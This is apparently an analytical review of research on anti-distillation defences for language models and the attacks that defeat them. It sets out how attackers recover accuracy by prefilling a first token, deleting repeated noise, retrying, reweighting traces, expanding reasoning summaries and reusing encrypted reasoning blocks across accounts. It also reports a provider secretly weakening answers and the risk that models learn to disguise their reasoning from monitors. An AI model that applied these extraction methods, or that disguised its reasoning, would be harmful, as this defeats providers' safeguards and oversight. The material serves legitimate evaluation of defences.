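It doesn't explain why the fragments are so far off topic. A likely reason lies in how the scores balance. The proxy's probabilities must still sum to 1 after any small change in its parameters, and it follows that the scores average to zero when each is weighted by the proxy's own probability:

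$$\sum_v p_P(v)\,\Delta(v) = 0$$

Suppose the proxy gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. If the unlikely token has a score of +9.9, the likely one has a score of only −0.1. Extreme scores are therefore possible only for tokens to which the proxy gives a low probability. The push of 1.0 in the examples above was a simplification, and a real push can be much larger for a token that does not fit the sentence.

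Repetition can start with a single stray token, which makes another copy more likely. Each copy strengthens the pattern until the trace reaches its length limit. By then the teacher's own distribution favours the nonsense, and entropy has fallen again. Low entropy thus preserves whatever pattern the text is already in, whether that is a sound calculation or repeated nonsense. In the traces that Libon and colleagues print, the longest repetitions come after the answer, when the model has nothing left to work out.

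Some possible damage is harder to spot, and an attacker who only deletes strange words would leave it in. In another of their traces, five prices that add up to $143 are totaled as $145, and the trace gives the price of a pair of shoes as $129 when it should be $41. One trace isn't enough to tell whether ADS caused these errors, since the teacher also gets some problems wrong without it.

Teacher accuracy understates how much antidistillation sampling can degrade the output customers receive. In one of the original examples, the question was how much a painter had earned in a month. The teacher's trace starts with "XML-Rpc" and a column of the word "fiber", followed by an apology that it is not designed to help with sales calculations. It then reaches the correct answer, $1,200, so it counts as a success in the teacher's measured accuracy, which was 71% at this setting. A customer might not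 consider the reply a success, and an attacker who looks at the traces at all will suspect a defence.

### Other ways to alter a teacher's output

ADS is one of several defences that change what a customer receives, and they act at different points. The usual tests don't include prefill, so we can only predict from the other defences' designs whether a fixed prefix would weaken them.

Fang and colleagues proposed the method most similar to ADS, a learned transformation of the teacher's logits, in 2026. It also acts on each token as the teacher generates it, so a prefix could matter for the same reason. If the prefix leads to text with larger gaps between the logits of the leading tokens, a given change to the logits will alter fewer tokens. This prediction is less certain than the one for ADS, because training could have produced a transformation that makes larger changes where the gaps are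 large.

DOGe, a defence from 2025, fine-tunes the teacher itself, so the teacher's own distribution contains the harmful tendencies. There is no separate disturbance that fixing the first word could remove. A prefix could still help if it put the teacher in a context where the fine-tuning had changed its behaviour less, such as partway through a clean derivation of the kind the original model would have written. That depends on how many different openings the fine-tuning covered. A one-word prefix seems unlikely to be enough, and a long one has a better chance.

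Other defences rewrite the trace after the teacher has finished it. PART, for example, removes the self-talk, such as "hmm" and "wait", that reasoning models produce. A short prefix should matter little against these defences, because the provider still rewrites whatever the teacher produces. The prefix might make the original trace slightly cleaner, but the attacker never sees the original.

The same holds for summaries, which remove most of the wording and many of the steps. Entropy doesn't matter when a summariser replaces the whole trace. A prefix would matter only if it led the model to reason somewhere the provider doesn't summarise, such as the visible answer, and that would bypass the defence rather than weaken it.

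Libon and colleagues also mention a measure revealed in March 2026, when source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. In some sessions, Anthropic's API silently added definitions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. This changes the model's context without directly modifying its token probabilities. A prefix comes after those instructions, so it can't remove the definitions, but it might steer a reply away from the invented tools.

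| Defence | When the provider intervenes | Would a fixed prefix plausibly weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| ADS | at each token | yes, if it widens the gaps between leading tokens |
| learned change to the logits | at each token | probably, for the same reason |
| fine-tuned teacher | before any request | perhaps, with a long prefix |
| rewritten trace | after the trace is complete | little |
| summarised trace | after the trace is complete | little, unless reasoning moves outside the trace |
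| invented tool definitions | before the reply begins | little |

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried another kind of hidden alteration on a commercial model in June 2026 and dropped it within days. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it disclosed in the 319-page system card that it would, without telling users, limit the model's effectiveness on requests about frontier language-model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips.

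Anthropic named three possible methods: modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (directions added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. All three methods differ from ADS, which scores individual tokens by their effect on a student. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid speeding up rival developers who used Claude as an assistant, while ADS is meant to spoil training data.

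Accounts differ on whether the hidden limits also applied to distillation. Clubic's *Anthropic s'excuse*, a French report that relays one from The Verge, describes them as a filter against distillation that secretly made replies unusable. The original system card contradicts this. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the relevant passage on 10 June, before Anthropic replaced it. The passage contrasts the hidden limits with the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation attempts", which were all visible to users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had reported on launch day that Fable 5 handed some distillation requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apology concerned only the safeguards for frontier development. It is therefore probable that distillation requests had a visible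 safeguard from the start and that later reports confused two policies with a similar commercial purpose.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported a fierce reaction from AI safety experts as well as critics of closed models. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to the best models for research in an underhand way. The basic complaint was that users could not tell when they had received a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible.

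Anthropic explained its original choice of a hidden safeguard in a fuller statement, which Willison (2026) quoted on 11 June. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false positives. The argument also applies to some extent to distillers, since a clear refusal shows an attacker which requests to change. It applies less to ADS, because the stray tokens ADS produces reveal the defence.

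Quietly degrading a model was also technically difficult. Anthropic reports in the revised system card that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures and that it saw signs of distress in them. It says the launched version did not increase those signs.

The revised policy treats distillation attempts and frontier AI development as separate triggers, but users see the same result for both. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model and the user gets a notice. On the main API, the server blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has opted in to the weaker model. Anthropic warned that the change would cause more false positives for ordinary users while it refined the classifiers.

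## The same defence tested with and without prefill

Libon and colleagues tested ADS against attackers with and without prefill, keeping everything else the same. Fixing one token at the start of each reply made the student about 5 percentage points more accurate. But the attackers without prefill also did far better than the original tests of ADS suggested, just by cleaning their data and asking again.

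### The set-up

The teacher, proxy, student and training procedure match those of Savani and colleagues. The attacker has 5,231 word problems, 70% of the GSM8K training set, so $D = 5{,}231$ throughout. The provider uses the teacher's traces for the other 30% to compute the loss gradient that the ADS scores depend on. This tunes the defence to the same kind of problem the attacker wants to learn, which a provider serving millions of different requests could not do.

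The main experiments use five strengths of the defence, from $\lambda = 0.0553$ to $\lambda = 0.107$. Over this range the teacher still solves at least 70% of the problems, compared with about 90% without ADS. Libon and colleagues assume that no provider would accept a larger loss. This limit is generous, because a teacher that solves 70% of the problems fails about three times as often as it does without ADS.

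To score a student, the experimenters let it write its reasoning, append a phrase that introduces a final answer, and let it write 32 more tokens. This gives credit to a student that reasons correctly but keeps writing without stating an answer. Appending the phrase is a kind of prefill, but attackers can always do it to their own model.

Two baselines help in interpreting the results: a student trained on ordinary traces from the undefended teacher, and the student before any distillation, prompted with a few worked examples. When the attacker trains on raw ADS traces, the student's accuracy falls by about 40% at the strongest of the five settings, and at the higher strengths it is lower than the undistilled student's.

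### Cleaning the traces

ADS traces often end in long runs of repeated nonsense. Libon and colleagues used a simple program to delete the repetitions before training, which required no extra calls and no knowledge of the defence. This alone raised the student's accuracy above its undistilled level at all five strengths.

In one of the printed traces, the problem is to work out how long a man spends on his dog each day. The teacher reaches the right answer, 72 minutes, and then fills the rest of the trace with a column of "xD". The program removes the column but leaves the stray word "Palest" attached to the start of a sentence. Since students improved so much on cleaned traces like this one, the repetitions probably did more harm than the stray words. The training loss adds up over tokens, so if a trace has 150 tokens of reasoning and 850 of nonsense, the nonsense makes up 85% of the tokens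 the student is trained on.

Other kinds of cleaning had mixed results. The best method deleted repetitions along with any tokens that GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, marked as likely noise. The student then lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher did. GPT-4o mini could only delete text, so it could not have improved the traces with mathematics of its own. Rewriting the traces with the student model worked about as well at these five strengths. Deleting every token to which the student gave a low probability made things worse, because it also removed ordinary words such as "Therefore" and the subjects of sentences. The main experiments clean the traces only by deleting repetitions, so they understate what an attacker could achieve by cleaning.

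### Asking again without more calls

A black-box attacker who knows the right answers can also retry failed problems. Libon and colleagues allowed up to one, two or three further attempts per problem, first holding the total number of calls at $Q = D$, so that each retry left another problem unasked. None of these schemes did noticeably better than asking each problem once and deleting the repetitions.

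A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher solves every problem with probability 0.7, independently at each attempt. If the attacker retries each failed problem up to $k$ times, a problem takes $1 + 0.3 + \dots + 0.3^k$ calls on average, and the attacker gets no correct trace with probability $0.3^{k+1}$.

| Further attempts allowed | Problems covered by 5,231 calls | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
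|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,231 | 3,662 | 1,569 |
| 1 | 4,024 | 3,662 | 362 |
| 2 | 3,763 | 3,662 | 102 |
| 3 | 3,692 | 3,662 | 30 |

Each call produces a correct trace with probability 0.7 whichever problem it goes to, so asking again only removes incorrect traces and doesn't change the number of correct ones. In practice, asking again should yield slightly fewer correct traces, because a problem the teacher has failed once is probably harder than average. When Libon and colleagues simply discarded incorrect traces, students improved only marginally, which agrees with the calculation.

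### Asking again with more calls

Extra calls change this, because the attacker can replace a bad trace without giving up another problem. Libon and colleagues raised $Q$ in steps from $D$ to $4D$ (20,924 calls), with up to two further attempts per problem in each pass through the set. Student accuracy rose steadily with $Q$. At the three smallest strengths, $2D$ calls brought the student almost back to the level it reached with an undefended teacher. Allowing only one further attempt gave nearly the same results.

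More correct answers in the training data do not seem to fully explain the gain. When Libon and colleagues lowered the teacher's accuracy by raising the temperature instead of using ADS, asking again until the answer was right made almost no difference to the student. A plausible reason is that an ordinary teacher's wrong answers still come with readable reasoning, whereas a wrong answer under ADS is often a sign that noise has disrupted the trace. Asking again under ADS would then select cleaner traces as well as correct answers.

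This method only works if the attacker can recognise a wrong answer. GSM8K comes with an answer key, and an attacker who wants to copy a model's programming skills can run tests on the code. Legal advice and essays have no comparable check, so an attacker would have to rely on something weaker, such as agreement between several replies. An attacker can delete repetitions or prefill a word without an answer key.

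### The matched-utility budget

A test with $Q = D$ measures the defence against an attacker who never asks twice. Libon and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable, because ADS damages the replies of honest customers too. A customer who needs a correct answer has to retry when the teacher fails, and the attacker has no reason to be more sparing. They therefore propose a matched-utility budget, in which $Q$ equals $D$ times the number of calls that a legitimate user would need, on average, to get a correct answer:

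$$Q_{\text{matched}} = D \times \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{p_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the defended teacher solves problem $i$ in one attempt. If the provider strengthens the defence, the $p_i$ fall and the attacker's budget grows, so the provider can't get a better score just by making the product worse.

The budget depends on how difficulty varies across problems as well as on the teacher's overall accuracy. If the teacher solves every problem with probability 0.7, it needs an average of 1.43 calls per problem. If it solves half of them with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.45, its accuracy is still 70%, but the average rises to 1.64 calls, which gives a budget of about 8,600. A single problem that the teacher can never solve makes the sum infinite. Libon and colleagues therefore average only over problems that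 the teacher solved within 16 attempts. At the five main strengths, this includes over 90% of the problems, so the true budget is somewhat larger than their estimate. At $\lambda = 0.182$, well outside the main range, it includes only 67%, and even the resulting underestimate exceeds $4D$.

A black-box attacker with the matched-utility budget almost completely restored the student at the higher of the five strengths, where the defence had looked best. Libon and colleagues interpolated this curve from the fixed budgets instead of running new experiments, but the steady rise with $Q$ makes the interpolation fairly safe.

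The reasoning behind the budget is weaker outside mathematics and programming. Customers usually don't know the answer to the question they ask, so they may accept a wrong reply instead of retrying. The formula also counts retries that an undefended teacher would have required anyway. The budget still seems a better default than one call per problem, which no one has justified except by convention.

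### Fixing the first token

For the prefill experiments, Libon and colleagues started every reply with the single token "First". They still deleted repetitions, allowed at most two further attempts and used the same range of budgets. The student's accuracy was about 5 points higher than under black-box access at every value of $Q$. At the larger budgets, it came close to the undefended level at all five strengths, compared with only three under black-box access with $2D$ calls.

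Prefill also helped the teacher at moderate and high strengths, where fewer traces remained incorrect after each round of retries. It made little difference at the smallest strength plotted, where most traces were clean to begin with.

The whole attack neutralises ADS, but the single prefilled token, which the paper credits for the result, adds about 5 points. Every attacker with prefill also deleted repetitions and asked again, and those two steps had already recovered much of the lost accuracy. The experiments don't show how a student would do if the attacker prefilled "First" and trained on the raw traces.

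Chance could explain part of a five-point gap at any one setting. In a concurrent study by Allouah and colleagues with the same three models, the standard error of the student's accuracy on GSM8K reached about 1.5 points over three training runs. But a similar gap at five different budgets is unlikely to be an accident. Comparisons between laboratories are much less reliable. Zico Kolter, presenting the work of Savani and colleagues in April 2025, gave a student accuracy of about 45% when the defended teacher scored 80%. Allouah and colleagues measured 34% when the teacher scored 82%. That difference is about twice the effect of the prefix, so only comparisons within one set-up can isolate the effect of prefill.

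### Does lower entropy explain the gain?

Libon and colleagues attribute the gain to fixing a sensible first token, which they say lowers the entropy of the tokens after it. The teacher's top choice then leads by a wider margin, so ADS changes it less often, and the trace stays closer to what the undefended teacher would have written.

The paper offers several measurements in support. Under black-box access, ADS changed the top token at a larger share of positions as the teacher's entropy rose, as expected from the flip condition. With the prefix, the median entropy over all generated tokens was lower at every strength, and the whole distribution shifted towards lower values. The paper also reports that flips were systematically rarer with the prefix, but according to its caption, the graph cited for this shows the shift in entropy, not the flips.

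Median entropy is a poor guide to flips. If these traces resemble the ones that Wang and colleagues measured, more than half the tokens are almost certain, and the median falls among tokens that ADS would hardly ever change. Most flips would occur at the uncertain minority of positions, so the shift in the whole distribution is better evidence. Repetition complicates both measures because repeated tokens are nearly certain, so the amount of repetition in a trace changes its median entropy regardless of what happens in the reasoning.

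A more serious problem is that lower entropy could be the result of fewer stray tokens rather than the cause. ADS tends to insert stray tokens at the start of a trace and between paragraphs, and G. and Lindsey found that the more surprising a token is, the higher the entropy that follows it. A trace with fewer stray tokens will therefore have lower entropy, even if something other than entropy kept them out. The prefix guarantees at least one fewer, because the attacker supplies the first token and ADS can't change it.

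A clean first token could help even if entropy does not fall overall. It could keep the student from learning to open its own reasoning with a nonsense word, which would disturb everything it writes next. It could also keep the teacher from repeating a stray first word. In one printed black-box trace, about a girl who practises the piano and the violin, the first word is "stamped", and it recurs more than a dozen times.

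Libon and colleagues print one prefilled trace, and it fits this explanation only partly. In it, the teacher solves a problem about the price of a pair of shoes that it had got wrong without the prefix. With "First", it added up the other purchases correctly and reached the right price, $41. But the stray name "Werner" appears at the start of the second paragraph and several times later. ADS could still disturb paragraph openings, though the arithmetic between them was correct. A single pair of traces can't show that the prefix made the difference, since the teacher might have got the problem right on a second attempt anyway.

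A third possible explanation is that the word "First" changes the teacher's style. The undefended teacher tends to begin with informal remarks ("Okay, so I need to figure out...") and often checks the same sum several times. Starting with "First" may lead it to set out numbered steps instead. Such traces are probably shorter, more likely to finish before the length limit, and easier for a small student to imitate. If so, "First" would improve the training data even with no defence in place.

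There is a hint of this in the results. The prefix raised student accuracy at every strength, but at the smallest strength it hardly changed the teacher's accuracy. Black-box attackers were already close to the undefended level there, so the prefix had little damage to undo. Any sizeable gain at that strength would be easier to explain by the style of the traces than by ADS making fewer changes.

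### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Libon and colleagues used one prefix, one teacher and one set of problems because they wanted to show that the interface can change the verdict on a defence, and one example is enough for that. Finding out why the prefix works would take more experiments, but most of them are inexpensive. The table gives the change in student accuracy to expect if each explanation were the only correct one.

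| Experiment | Lower entropy | Clean first token | Style of "First" traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefill "First" with ADS switched off | little change | little change | gain |
| switch ADS off for the first token only, with no prefill | small gain at most | most of the gain | no gain |
| prefill the teacher's usual opening, "Okay" | gain only if later entropy falls | similar gain | little or no gain |
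| prefill a sensible opening that raises later entropy | loss | gain | depends on the opening |

Prefilling "First" with ADS switched off is the most informative of these tests. It needs one new set of traces and one trained student, and it would show whether the 5 points have anything to do with the defence. The last row would be the best test of the entropy account. An opening that forces the teacher into an approach it would not otherwise take should raise entropy, as "Haggis is" did in the experiment by G. and Lindsey, while still preventing ADS from altering the first token.

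Testing more prefixes would also show whether the effect is general. With 20 prefixes, an experimenter could plot the gain in student accuracy against the change in later entropy. If entropy explains the gain, the points should fall near a line, and prefixes that leave entropy unchanged should bring no gain. The experimenter could also compare flip rates at positions with equal entropy. If the prefix works only through entropy, those rates should be the same with and without it.

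For a given problem, black-box traces that happen to begin with "First" follow the same distribution as traces prefilled with it, because ADS chooses each token from the prompt and the text so far. An attacker without prefill could collect these traces, but each one takes $1/P(\text{First})$ calls on average. If the defended teacher starts with "First" 5% of the time, a full set takes about 105,000 calls, or $20D$, compared with $D$ using prefill.

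Libon and colleagues already have some of this material, because they sampled up to 16 replies per problem to estimate the matched-utility budget. They could sort the replies to each problem by whether they begin with "First", another sensible word or a stray token. If the first two groups are equally clean and only the third is worse, then the choice of opening word doesn't matter as long as it isn't noise. The comparison has to be within each problem, because the teacher may write "First" more often on problems it solves easily.

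### A student that weighs its training data

An attacker can also recover much of the lost accuracy without prefill, extra calls or any editing of the text. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, kept every trace the teacher released but let the student learn more from some than from others. They treat distillation as a game in which the provider alters its outputs within a limit and the attacker then decides how much weight to give each one. For an attacker who can't move too far from the released data, the best weights have an exponential form:

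$$w(x, y) \propto e^{\eta\, v(x,y)}, \qquad v(x,y) = -\langle \nabla L,\ \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \rangle$$

Here $L$ is the student's loss on a separate set of examples of the target skill, $\pi$ is the student's distribution, and $\eta$ sets how selective the weighting is. The value $v$ estimates how much training on a trace would reduce $L$. In the experiments $\eta$ was 0.5, so a trace with a value 4 higher than another's got $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight.

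This is the ADS score with its sign reversed. The provider uses the inner product to find tokens that would harm a student, and the attacker uses it to find traces that would help one. The attacker has better information because it computes the gradient on the real student and updates it during training, whereas the provider must guess with a proxy. But the provider can intervene at every token, while the attacker can only reweight whole traces.

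Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher, proxy and student as Libon and colleagues, and averaged over three training runs. They also tested their own defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which takes less compute. PoE samples each token from a blend of the teacher's and the proxy's distributions, $p_{\text{teacher}}^{1-\gamma}\, p_{\text{proxy}}^{\gamma}$, which makes the teacher less likely to write things that the proxy would not.

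| Problems and defence | Teacher accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, weighted traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| GSM8K, PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| MATH, ADS | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| MATH, PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% |

On GSM8K, ADS lowered the student's score by 23 points when the student trained on all traces equally, but by only 5 when it weighted them. In the rows without a defence, weighting the traces brought no gain, so the improvement comes from undoing the defence. The prefill result lacks that control. ADS also loses its lead over PoE, which is faster. On GSM8K, generation with PoE takes 1.6 times as long as undefended generation, compared with 2.9 times for ADS.

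Weighting the traces still added 12 points to the student's accuracy under ADS when Allouah and colleagues replaced the provider's 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and retuned the strength.

Simple cleaning helped much less in one of their experiments. They discarded every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or long repetitions of a token, and the student trained on the remaining ADS traces gained only 2.6 points. Libon and colleagues got a much larger gain by deleting repetitions, probably because they removed only the repeated passage and kept the rest of the trace. Many ADS traces contain a sound solution followed by nonsense, so discarding the whole trace loses the solution too.

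An attacker could use prefill to get cleaner traces and then weighting to pick out the best of them. No one has measured the effect of doing both. The combined gain would probably be less than the sum of the two, since both would partly repair the same damage. Allouah and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker can recover, and call the work on budgets and interfaces complementary. Their attack is limited, however, because the student needs a set of good examples of the skill to calculate the values, and an attacker entering a new field may not have one.

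### Choosing a threat model

Libon and colleagues draw three principles for testing a defence from the case study, including that budgets should reflect how many calls a real attacker could make instead of the size of a benchmark. The matched-utility budget is one way to set them. Here, $4D$ is about 21,000 calls, which is modest by that standard. Anthropic attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to the smallest of the three campaigns it described in February 2026.

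Providers should test a defence with the same interface profile as the API on which they will deploy it, and repeat the test whenever that API changes. A result obtained without prefill is weak evidence about DeepSeek's API, which offers prefill, but may apply to the current Claude models, which don't. For ADS, the results with and without prefill differ by only about 5 points. A provider could not make ADS effective by removing prefill, because black-box attackers with enough calls already recover most of the loss.

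The last principle is that papers proposing new defences should report results for several combinations of budget and interface. This requires a lot of training, since five strengths, five budgets and two interfaces make 50 combinations, each with its own student. Libon and colleagues themselves left out attackers with fewer calls than prompts, APIs that return logprobs, and providers that summarise or filter the traces. Neither they nor Allouah and colleagues tested students that train further after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) did so in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, and found that ADS at low to moderate strength has almost no lasting effect on a student that then trains by reinforcement learning.

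Measuring student and teacher accuracy may not be enough to judge a defence, even when it is tested under many threat models. Allouah and colleagues examined a defence that rewrites traces and reportedly cuts the student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6% without hurting the teacher's. In the published training data, the rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to 2. Traces that short teach a student very little, but they are also of little use to a customer who wants to follow the reasoning.

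Later work on defences has followed the advice unevenly. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) criticises earlier studies for assuming a naive attacker, and tests its defence against a paraphrasing program and clean-up by a 14-billion-parameter language model. Paraphrasing did not restore the student's performance. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) still defines the adversary as someone who collects the traces and trains on them with the standard objective.

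The ADS researchers do not appear to have published a reply to either set of experiments. In his 2025 talk, Kolter had already conceded that Savani and colleagues' method could be circumvented by filtering or sampling after the fact ("I'm sure you can circumvent this"), and he called it an initial exploration that was not yet practical. He did not mention prefill.

Savani has since co-authored one version of a paper on a different defence, TraceGuard. The paper appeared before the results of Libon and colleagues. In the April version, *Protecting the Trace*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker who notices a defence will adapt to it, so a provider should alter a few important sentences and keep the text grammatical. That would leave far less visible nonsense for an attacker to delete. TraceGuard also edits the trace after the teacher has finished writing it, so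 an attacker could not prevent the damage by supplying the first word.

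## Hidden reasoning: text-only attacks and attacks that control the context

Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can read at most a summary of a model's reasoning trace. Many also receive the whole trace in encrypted form and have to send it back for the model to keep access to it.

Providers hide traces to hinder distillers, and also because traces often contain material the model would leave out of a reply. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) mentions users' private data, tool outputs and harmful information. A provider could train the model to keep such material out of its reasoning too, but the model might then learn to disguise its thinking, which would make the trace less useful for monitoring.

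### What the customer gets back

Claude returns a thinking block before its answer, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. The block contains a readable part and a signature, a long string that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The readable part is a summary written by a different model, and on most recent Claude models it is empty unless the customer asks for it. The customer pays for every reasoning token either way. No setting returns the raw trace, and several recent models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for these refusals even when the model has produced no output.

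The encrypted copy exists because the API is stateless. When Claude calls a tool, it stops and continues the same reply in a later request. For Claude to continue from its earlier reasoning, the customer's software has to send that reasoning back with the request. OpenAI sends encrypted reasoning for the same purpose when it doesn't store a customer's responses. When it does store them, its server can keep the reasoning, and the customer refers to it by an identifier.

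The encryption also protects the block against tampering. The server uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the block's contents. If a customer changes a single character, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the block. Customers therefore cannot read the model's reasoning or forge it.

### Between black-box access and prefill

Let $c$ be the conversation so far and $r$ the hidden trace. The model draws $r$ from $P(r \mid c)$ and then its answer from $P(y \mid c, r)$. Someone who prefills the reasoning on DeepSeek's API chooses how $r$ begins, which encryption rules out. But if the server accepts the same encrypted block after a different conversation $c'$, the attacker can obtain answers from

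$$P(y \mid c', r)$$

The attacker chooses the context around the reasoning but can't read or write the reasoning. This gives more control than black-box access, in which a customer can't place an earlier trace in a new context, but less than prefill access.

The server has to decrypt the block before the model can use it, so the model still reads $r$ as ordinary text. The reasoning $r$ stays secret only if the model doesn't reveal it in any context the attacker can construct, which is why Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden". If the server accepts the block only after the original $c$, the attacker has far fewer contexts to try.

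### Rebuilding traces from summaries

An attacker may not need the hidden trace. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues tested an attack that uses only the text any customer can read. A weak model, the expander, turns each summary and answer into a full worked solution. The solution should be about as useful for training as the hidden trace, but it doesn't have to match it. The student trains on these solutions and then by reinforcement learning, which has it attempt many problems and makes its successful attempts more likely.

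Their first teacher was an open Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, whose real traces were available for comparison. The student was the base model Llama-3.2-3B, and the expander was its instruction-tuned version. Another model wrote the summaries, which named each step and its key result but left out the full derivations. The training set had about 8,000 questions. The table gives the student's accuracy.

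| Training of the student | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| full traces | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| expanded summaries | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| second round of both stages, full traces | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
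| second round of both stages, expanded summaries | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

Immediately after distillation, the student trained on full traces scored higher on every benchmark than the student trained on expanded summaries. After reinforcement learning, the two scored nearly the same on the harder benchmarks, Minerva Math and MATH500, averaging 21.5% with full traces and 21.8% with expanded summaries. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 16.1%.

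On GSM8K, however, the student with expanded summaries was still 12 points behind the student with full traces and did worse than with no distillation. Javaheri and colleagues reasonably focus on the harder benchmarks because attackers want skills their student lacks. But both of those benchmarks draw on the same MATH problems, so they are not independent tests. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 20%, the standard error on MATH500 is about 1.8 points, so a real difference of 2 or 3 points could go undetected. A second round of training on harder questions closed the gap on GSM8K, but the student with full traces then led by 2.2 points on the harder benchmarks.

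Two controls help explain the gain. When the expander wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, the student did no better after reinforcement learning than a student with no distillation, so the useful information came from the teacher. Training directly on the summaries helped at first, but that gain also disappeared after reinforcement learning, so the student needed the steps written out, even if by a weak model.

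### Why reinforcement learning narrows the gap

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a correct solution that the student sometimes finds by itself. If the student solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, known as pass@k, is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose distillation on approximate traces raises $p$ on a hard problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The student's accuracy on that problem is then only 2%, so a test before reinforcement learning would show little improvement. But the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 0.8% to 15%, so reinforcement learning has a successful attempt to learn from much more often.

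The experiments fit this account. Reinforcement learning gave higher single-attempt accuracy than distillation in seven of the eight base models in the main comparison, while distillation raised pass@k more when $k$ was large. All five models that went through both stages did best with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The gain over reinforcement learning alone was 6 to 7 points for a Llama and a Gemma model but at most 1.3 points for three Qwen models.

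Javaheri and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that they call speculative. Distillation reduces $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$, where $q$ is the teacher's distribution and $\pi$ is the student's. This measure becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes, so the student learns to cover all the teacher's approaches, including some it can't carry out reliably.

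For reinforcement learning, they imagine a perfect teacher $q^*(y) \propto \exp(R(y)/\beta)$, where the reward $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Reversing the order of the two distributions gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q^*) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,E_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - H(\pi) + \log Z$$

where $Z$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Minimising this is the same as maximising the expected reward plus $\beta$ times the student's entropy, a common objective in reinforcement learning. The student can do well on this objective by concentrating on a few correct solutions and ignoring the rest. Distillation therefore widens the range of solutions the student might try, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones reliable.

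### Poisoned traces after reinforcement learning

The same reasoning suggests reinforcement learning (RL) could repair the damage ADS does to a student. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. Low, mild and high poisoning cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. They repeated the low and mild settings with Llama-3.2-3B as the student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The figures are averages over the three benchmarks, before and after RL.

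| Traces used for distillation | Qwen student, before RL | Qwen student, after RL | Llama student, before RL | Llama student, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| unpoisoned | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| low poisoning | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| mild poisoning | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| high poisoning | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

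Low and mild poisoning lowered the Qwen student's score by 3 and 7 points before reinforcement learning, but did not lower it afterwards. However, unpoisoned traces added only 0.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, so the defence had almost no benefit to remove. Minerva Math is a better test because unpoisoned traces added 2.5 points there. Traces with low and mild poisoning added 2.4 and 2.3 points, so the attacker kept nearly all of the benefit.

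The Llama results suggest the opposite. Even low poisoning left the student 5.6 points below the one trained on unpoisoned traces, and 2 points below a student that had skipped distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the students did worse because their teacher was worse. That may be so, but the defence has still worked if distillation leaves the attacker worse off than skipping it. The paper's headline finding that the defence breaks after reinforcement learning is therefore based on one very small student. However, the defence also lowers the teacher's accuracy by a tenth, which Javaheri and colleagues think is probably too much for any provider to accept.

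None of these attackers used prefill. Libon and colleagues gained 5 points by fixing the first token. That gain might also shrink after reinforcement learning, but no one has tested this.

### Encrypted blocks outside their conversation

Before August 2026, an attacker could also get the real traces. The weakness became public in May, when the cryptographer Matthew Green examined the encrypted blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic (*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, 2026). He found that both companies' servers rejected altered blocks but accepted intact ones in other sessions and even other accounts, which suggested that each company used a single key for everyone. In one test, a number from a hidden trace appeared in a reply to a different account. However, the models mostly still withheld information that their original instructions had told them to keep secret.

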